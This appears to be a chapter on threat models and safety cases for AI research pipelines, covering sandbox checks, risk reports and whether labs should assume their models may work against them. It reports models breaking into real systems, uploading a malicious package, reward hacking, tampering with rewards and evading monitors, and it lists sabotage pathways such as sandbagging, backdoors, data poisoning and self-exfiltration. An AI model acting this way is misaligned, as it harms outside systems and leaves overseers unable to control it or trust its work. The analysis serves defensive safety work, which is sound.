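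Anyscale's argument is consistent with Ray's declaration, but it does not reduce the harm to users who failed to meet the condition. The declaration also influenced official records. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) marks the missing login as disputed in *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*. A later NVD entry, *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), concerned a login option that Ray had added but left off by default. The body that oversees such entries had this one withdrawn, partly because the issue was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model. An organisation that looks only for confirmed vulnerabilities could therefore miss a route that attackers use.

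Anyscale released a tool that checks whether a Ray installation has open ports. Since Ray 2.52.0, users can also require a secret token, which Ray's developers describe as an addition to a closed network, not a replacement for it. The software company Red Hat now enforces a controlled network for Ray by default on its own AI platform, according to its *Implementing best practices*. Unlike a warning, this default protects users who never read the documentation.

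The other condition, that the code is trusted, is a problem for any research pipeline. The leaf laboratory treats the generator's scripts as untrusted, so if it trains its classifiers on Ray, it breaks this condition in the first cycle. Ray does not isolate jobs in the same cluster from one another, and its developers advise users who need isolation to run separate clusters. A laboratory should therefore check its list of adversaries against the threats excluded by each component it uses.

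### When to revise a declaration

Most of these assumptions failed after something had changed, or after someone had received a warning. The cases suggest the following triggers for a review:

| Trigger | What to check again in the leaf pipeline | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Whether the generator could do more harm with the access it already has | AISI kept a judgement that it had made for earlier models |
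| New tools, credentials or prompts | Where each permitted service can lead, and who shares its login | OpenAI's package store |
| Many more runs, or more agents at once | How often a rare failure would occur, and whether agents can pass on what they find | OpenAI's message board |
| A new partner | Whether both sides have tested what they mean by "no internet" | Anthropic and Irregular |
| An alert | Whether any line of the declaration is now false | OpenAI's alert of June 27 |
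| An incident, including someone else's | Whether the laboratory relies on the same assumption | Anthropic's search of its records |

Prompts belong in the table because they can greatly change behaviour. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the prompt and harness of its commercial products could reduce models' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A good safety record with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of safety with another.

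The number of agents running at once matters separately from the total number of runs. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they are properly isolated, about one agent will find it on average. If they can share notes, there is a 70% chance that all 1,200 will be able to use it, because only one agent has to find it.

An outside incident helps a laboratory only if the laboratory asks which of its own assumptions the incident calls into question. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity on July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. Someone who read OpenAI's case as a sandbox escape would have seen no reason to change AISI's test, which gave agents open internet access. It was more useful to ask whether agents stay within their task when it seems impossible, because AISI's test also assumed they would.

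Each trigger needs a person with the authority to stop the run. The leaf pipeline runs on weekends without staff, so its harness should stop the run automatically after an alert and wait until Monday. At worst, the laboratory would lose one weekend of computing to a false alarm.

### Checking assumptions before a run

Anthropic's new rules apply to organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, the access keys stay outside it, and the evaluator confirms this configuration before every evaluation. That check would probably have caught the open connection at Irregular.

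A simple connection test would not have been enough at OpenAI, because the containers had no direct route to the internet. The leaf laboratory should also test each permitted service, such as by asking its package store to fetch an arbitrary web page. Passing these tests does not guarantee safety, and Anyscale warns users of its port checker that a clean result can be wrong if traffic reaches Ray by a route the tool does not cover.

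Anthropic therefore also wants the model under test to look for weaknesses. The model first analyses the sandbox's configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. It makes these attempts under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The rules recommend testing at length, since an evaluation may involve thousands of runs and a few attempts would miss a weakness that agents rarely find.

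Evaluators must also confirm that each task is solvable in principle. Repeated failure does not prove that a task is impossible, because a model that solves it in 1% of attempts still has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. A worked solution is better evidence. The leaf laboratory could accidentally create an impossible task if 60 of its 2,000 test labels were wrong and it required a score of 98%. A perfect classifier would score 97%, so only a script that exploited the errors could pass.

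Under the rules, evaluators should also write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access" in prompts. If someone has left the connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated. Neither wording blocks a connection, so Anthropic also requires live monitoring by a system that knows the permitted scope and can end the run.

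Checks made before the start can also go out of date. OpenAI points out that several unrelated changes over a few days can together open a gap, and it is developing AI tools that regularly try to break its own protections. In the leaf pipeline, the harness could repeat the connection and label-access tests between cycles.

### Safety cases for training runs

A laboratory can combine these checks in a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a particular run is acceptably safe. A declaration states what the laboratory relies on. A safety case has to give reasons to believe that those things are true of this model, this configuration and this number of runs. For the leaf pipeline, part of one might read:

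- **Claim:** no script can send data outside the laboratory this weekend.
- **Argument:** the GPU machine has no outside connection, and the package store serves only a fixed local copy.
- **Evidence:** on Friday, direct connections and requests through the store both failed, and the current model did not get out in 200 supervised attempts.
- **Conditions:** the claim lapses if anyone changes the model, the store or the network settings, or if a monitor reports a connection.

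The last line makes the argument useful during the run. If OpenAI's responders had worked with such a document on June 27, anyone who wanted to continue the run would have had to show why it was still safe when agents were using the store as a route to other systems.

It is harder to make a safety case for a training run than for tests of a finished model, because training changes the model. OpenAI found that one of the runs behind its internal model rewarded out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure, and that such probing became more common as the run went on. Evidence gathered early in a run could therefore be out of date by the end. A safety case for training has to specify when the laboratory will test the model again and which results will stop the run. OpenAI plans such thresholds, with separate levels for immediate containment, correction during training and correction before the next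 run.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Some flawed environments had stayed in use after automatic monitors flagged them, because human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. A safety case that cites human review as evidence should therefore include how often the reviewers are wrong.

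A safety case, like a declaration, can omit a threat, and its author usually wants the run to go ahead, so someone else should decide whether the argument is good enough. That person will need to distinguish evidence about the sandbox from evidence about the model's behaviour. A blocked connection is evidence about the sandbox whatever the model's motives, but two hundred failed escape attempts don't show that the sandbox is strong unless the model was really trying to escape.

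## Should a project assume that its model may work against it on purpose?

A laboratory often can't tell whether a model that failed to escape was really trying, so it has to decide what to assume about the model's intentions. Treating the model as adversarial is more expensive because it requires independent re-runs, stronger isolation and human review of the output the laboratory keeps. The laboratory could assume the worst of every model, go by how models have behaved so far, or go by what a model could do unnoticed.

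### Assume the worst

A project should design its protections for a hostile model, whichever model it uses. Nobody can yet verify a model's intentions, because nobody can read its weights the way they read source code. A laboratory that wrongly assumes good intentions may discover the mistake only after the model has done damage. A guarantee that covers any code a model could write, like the one LACUNA's compiler offers, holds whatever the model intends.

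However, such guarantees cover only harms that designers can describe as limits on code. Suppose a new training method would raise the leaf classifier's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. A hostile generator implements it with one badly chosen setting, which reduces the gain to 0.3 points. That is well within the noise of the test, so the laboratory drops the method. The script stays in its sandbox, opens no forbidden file and receives an accurate score. A laboratory that consistently assumed hostility could not rely on any negative result from its generator, so it would have little reason to use one.

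A defender of this position can reply that a project need not apply it everywhere. The project can assume hostility when protecting labels and access keys, because keeping them out of the model's reach takes little effort. For research results, it can have a person or an unrelated model implement a method again, but only where wrongly rejecting the method would be a serious mistake. This is sensible advice, but for results it gives up the position's main attraction, a guarantee that holds for any model. The project must instead judge how much checking is enough.

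### Go by observed behaviour

Some people think a model's record in tests and daily use is the best evidence of what it will do next. They say this record contains little deliberate sabotage, and that heavy controls slow research. They therefore think a project should defend against mistakes, outsiders and score-seeking, and prepare for a hostile model once there are signs of hostility.

Some evidence supports the view that a project need not assume its model may work against it on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. Prioritizing security can also delay other work. While security took priority in 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments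 for several weeks, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

A clean record is informative only if sabotage would have shown up in it, and a laboratory rarely knows how likely that is. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is inclined to sabotage, and the model then passes an audit that harmless models always pass. The chance falls to about 0.5% if the audit catches 90% of sabotage-prone models, but only to about 4% if it catches 20%, perhaps because such models recognise that they are being tested.

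However, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data.

The best reply to the objection is to observe models more, especially in real use, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested. In the 2026 incidents, the models' actions were visible to anyone who read the transcripts. This reply works for misbehaviour that a model doesn't conceal, provided someone checks.

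### Go by ability

A threat model based on ability covers any harm the model could do undetected, whether or not it is inclined to do it. Ability is easier to test than intention because testers can tell a model to attempt sabotage and see whether a monitor notices. If the model fails when told to try, it would probably also fail if it were hostile. Inclinations are harder to test because they can vary with the situation, and no laboratory can test every situation.

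In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmless main task and a harmful side task without revealing the side task. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* found that Claude Opus 4 could not keep the side task out of its written reasoning.

This view also explains how a better-behaved model can be more dangerous. If it is also more capable, it can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. In April 2026, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released, but rated its risk higher than that of earlier models.

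The main weakness of going by ability is that tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Better prompts or extra training might reveal more, and Anthropic did not have high confidence that it had drawn out all of Opus 4's skill at sabotage. A hostile model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. As models improve, they may become able to do almost anything undetected, and going by ability would then be the same as assuming the worst.

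On sandbagging, Anthropic replied that it had trained Opus 4 hard to perform well, which makes deliberate failure difficult to sustain, and that the model's unreliability fitted a gradual trend across earlier models. Neither reason helps if ability jumps between models, as it did in the container-escape tests. It is less of a problem that the two positions merge, because this gives a laboratory a threshold for assuming that its model may work against it on purpose. The threshold is reached when a model told to sabotage its work can do so without the monitors noticing, so it depends on the monitors as well as the model. METR (2026) found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring but judged that current models would find them very hard to exploit.

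### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Anthropic's risk reports combine evidence about behaviour with evidence about ability. The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defines sabotage as a model using its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The 2026 reports list eight pathways by which this could happen. Four of them run directly through research and the code behind it:

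- **Diffuse sandbagging:** the model does slightly worse work across many safety-related tasks.
- **Targeted sabotage:** it undermines particular pieces of safety research, for instance by altering their results.
- **Code backdoors:** it plants hidden weaknesses that a future misaligned model could use.
- **Poisoned training data:** it tampers with the material from which a future model will learn.

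In the other four pathways, a model copies itself out of the company, keeps running inside it without permission, undermines research at another AI developer, or manipulates decisions in a major government. The 2025 pilot had a ninth pathway, in which a model harms its developer by leaking secrets. Anthropic was least able to rule out this pathway, but also considered it the furthest from directly causing a catastrophe.

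| Report | Main models | What the argument relies on | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Weakness at long tasks and at deception; no stable dangerous goals; similarity to earlier models; partial monitoring | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Experience with earlier models; alignment tests that the model could not undermine; limited ability to reason without writing it down; monitoring | Very low but not negligible |
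| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Little ability to act covertly; no sign of severe misalignment across many situations; monitoring and blocking | Low |

The pilot's argument is strongest against long plans, which give an unreliable model many chances to expose itself. Suppose monitors notice each harmful step independently with probability 0.5. A ten-step plan then goes unnoticed about once in 1,000 attempts, while a one-step back door goes unnoticed half the time. Anthropic likewise found less reassurance against harm from one-off actions.

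Part of this argument weakened within months. In the pilot, Anthropic relied on the fact that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. By February, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) made eight claims. The first is that "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities." The next three are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from hidden misalignment in particular situations is low. Two more concern how likely Anthropic's safeguards are to mitigate the harm. The last two are that its list of threats is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered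 misalignment is low.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the argument claim by claim. By this account, Anthropic breaks down the risk from each type of misalignment as follows:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of harm that safeguards do not prevent

Two of these factors depend on the claim about covert capabilities. If a model can hide what it does, audits will underestimate the probability, and monitors will prevent less of the harm. If the estimates of both factors are ten times too low, the result is a hundred times too low. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. The limitations it lists include that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as they grow, and that they may recognise tests more often than it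 thinks.

Together, the claims would have implied a "very low" risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. In a later assessment of two newer models, Anthropic attributed the change to the incidents disclosed that summer. The new rating therefore doesn't mean Anthropic had found a model sabotaging its research.

### What outside reviewers disputed

METR has reviewed several of these reports and has tended to accept the conclusion while criticising the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, but disputed that "instinctual" misaligned reasoning would have shown up in the evidence. If the review is right, a misaligned model's written reasoning could look harmless.

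A more serious criticism concerned the February report's section on automated research, which argues that the models are far from replacing human researchers. METR accepted this conclusion, but its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support it. The section is about accelerating research, not sabotage, but anyone who judges the risk of sabotage by a model's abilities needs the same evidence about what models can do.

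*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the August report. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. thezvi sums up the result in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low. A review based on the developer's own report can test the reasoning, but it can't discover an incident that the report leaves out.

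thezvi also accepts the overall rating but rejects two of the claims behind it. One is that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from severe misalignment that nobody had noticed. If the misalignment affected many situations and still escaped notice, the safeguards have probably missed it as well. The other is that the list of threats is sufficient. Anthropic designed its defences with eight pathways in mind, so the fact that they cover those eight says little about how they would handle a ninth. The same criticism applies to any declaration that lists threats, including the leaf laboratory's.

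### A model trained on 80 hackable environments

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment shows how behaviour that looks hostile can develop from ordinary training. Anthropic used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. It trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 environments from its production work, each containing tasks and a way of scoring them. In some, models had already cheated during a real training run, and in others, reviewers had found that cheating was possible.

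The researchers then put the model into simulated scenarios, some of them based on the incidents at OpenAI and AISI. It tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems belonging to its own company and to outsiders. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat on a task.

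Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on an earlier version of the model, from before this training, and on several of its publicly available models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is more informative because the two versions differ only in the added training. But it doesn't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of long training on difficult tasks. To do that, researchers would need a third version, trained for just as long on environments without these flaws.

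Another language model simulated the response to every command, including whether an attack worked, so the results are evidence of what the trained model would try to do, not of what it could do to a real network. The trained model may also have suspected that the setting was simulated. Because Anthropic chose environments it knew were hackable, the experiment does not estimate how often ordinary training has this effect.

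In an independent study, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom partially replicated an earlier Anthropic result in which models that learned to reward hack also became misaligned on unrelated tasks. Anthropic does not regard cheating in training as the only cause of misalignment, or of the 2026 incidents.

### What the pre-release audits missed

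Anthropic's assessment of September 9 makes it less certain that a developer can prevent this behaviour by removing flawed environments, as the comparison models might suggest. Discussing the four break-ins, Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

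In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the transcript with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but generally continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore doesn't fully explain the attack.

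Good behaviour was also weak evidence. When Anthropic re-ran the transcript of the internal research model that had stopped its attack, the model continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. In every case the newer models first stated that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so the result doesn't show whether they would have avoided such actions on the real internet. A more realistic simulation would be more informative, but a fully realistic one would be hard to distinguish from giving the model real targets.

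An incomplete search of past records can miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan missed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had committed in January. The company found it in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anyone who judges a model by its past behaviour therefore needs to know how much of that behaviour has been examined.

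### When motive changes the controls

A score-seeking model can have reasons to do almost everything an adversarial one would do. If the answers are on another machine, it has a reason to get credentials, break into that machine, and disable any monitor that would stop it. Anthropic's cheating model did much of this in simulation, but it appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader, and the researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research.

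A model's motive hardly matters for containment. A sandbox that keeps scripts away from the labels works equally well against a model that only seeks a high score and a model that is hostile, and it must be equally strong if the two have the same abilities. A laboratory can justify hypervisor isolation by the risk of score-seeking alone, without persuading anyone that the model might be hostile.

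Motive matters more for the work the model delivers. A score-seeking generator has no reason to make a script perform worse as long as the score measures that performance, but an adversarial generator may deliberately weaken the script, as with the badly chosen setting in the new training method. A better evaluator addresses score-seeking but does not show whether the generator held back. The laboratory has to compare the generator's work with work from an independent source to detect that.

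This distinction is weaker for qualities that the score doesn't measure. A score-seeking generator might put little effort into documenting a script or checking it for rare failures, because neither raises its score. That could amount to diffuse sandbagging, in the August report's terms, even without any intent to cause harm. thezvi thinks that sandbagging from lack of motivation already happens to some extent and is harder to catch than the conscious kind.

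The remedy also depends on why the model misbehaves. If it learned to cheat in flawed training environments, its developer can fix those environments and retrain from an earlier copy of the model. That may not help if the model has a goal that does not depend on the score. A laboratory that rents its model can neither fix the environments nor retrain the model, so it has less to gain from finding out why the model misbehaves.

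### Three projects

A student might have a model write scripts for a small experiment on a laptop that holds saved passwords, private files and the only copy of a thesis. If the student plans for everything the model could do, the threat model has to include a lot, because nobody is monitoring the laptop and even a weak model could read those files unnoticed. Judging by how models tend to behave, the most likely harm is a deleted folder or a false result. Either way, the student can run the scripts in a virtual machine with no passwords or network access, and keep a backup elsewhere. These measures also protect against most of what a hostile model could do to the laptop.

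The student can check the result itself by reading the short script and repeating the main measurement by hand. In its February report, Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely in a similar case, where models can't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people are heavily involved in reviewing their work. The student therefore has little reason to add further controls against deliberate sabotage.

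The three positions lead to different choices on a university cluster with shared data. Suppose forty research groups use the cluster, each group chooses its own model, and some of the data comes from patients. The administrators can't rely on observed behaviour, because they don't know which models will run next month, and AISI's tests showed how much models can differ. If each group independently has a 1% chance per year of using a model that attacks shared systems, the chance of at least one attack per year is about 33%.

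The administrators should therefore protect whatever the groups share on the assumption that a model may work against them on purpose. They can give each job access only to its own group's data, block network access by default and keep the storage controls out of reach of any job. They set this up once for all forty groups, so the work per project is modest. Each group can still rely on its model's observed behaviour when deciding how carefully to check its own results, since a mistake there mainly harms the group itself, unless another group or a hospital relies on those results.

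A developer whose model writes the training code for its successor has the strongest reason to assume hostility. February's report also describes a situation in which models routinely do significant technical work with very little human oversight, much as senior staff do. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage "highly plausible" in that situation, though the likelihood would also depend on the model's goals and on how closely people monitor it.

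Such a developer can rely less on past behaviour. If the current model also writes or runs the successor's tests, a clean result partly depends on the model under suspicion. A back door or a poisoned dataset could also remain after the developer retires the model that planted it, much as Thompson's altered compiler passed its back door on to later versions. The most capable model may also be one that outsiders have never used. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos.

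Monitoring is only a partial safeguard. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic told US regulators in October 2026 that its monitoring does not cover every internal use of its models and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour.

The developer's threat model should therefore include deliberate sabotage of the code, data and tests that shape the successor, even if the developer has never seen the current model attempt any. People who did not rely on the model should write the decisive tests, and someone should review every change to the rewards and training data. The developer should also keep an earlier model and its training code so that it can return to them.

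These measures would slow the work and still do little to catch diffuse sandbagging, because each slightly weak result looks like an ordinary failure. To check for it, the developer could have people or an unrelated model repeat a random sample of safety tasks and compare the results. With 50 tasks, a fall in the model's success rate from 80% to 75% would be less than one standard error (about 6 points) and easy to miss. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take more than a thousand repeated tasks.
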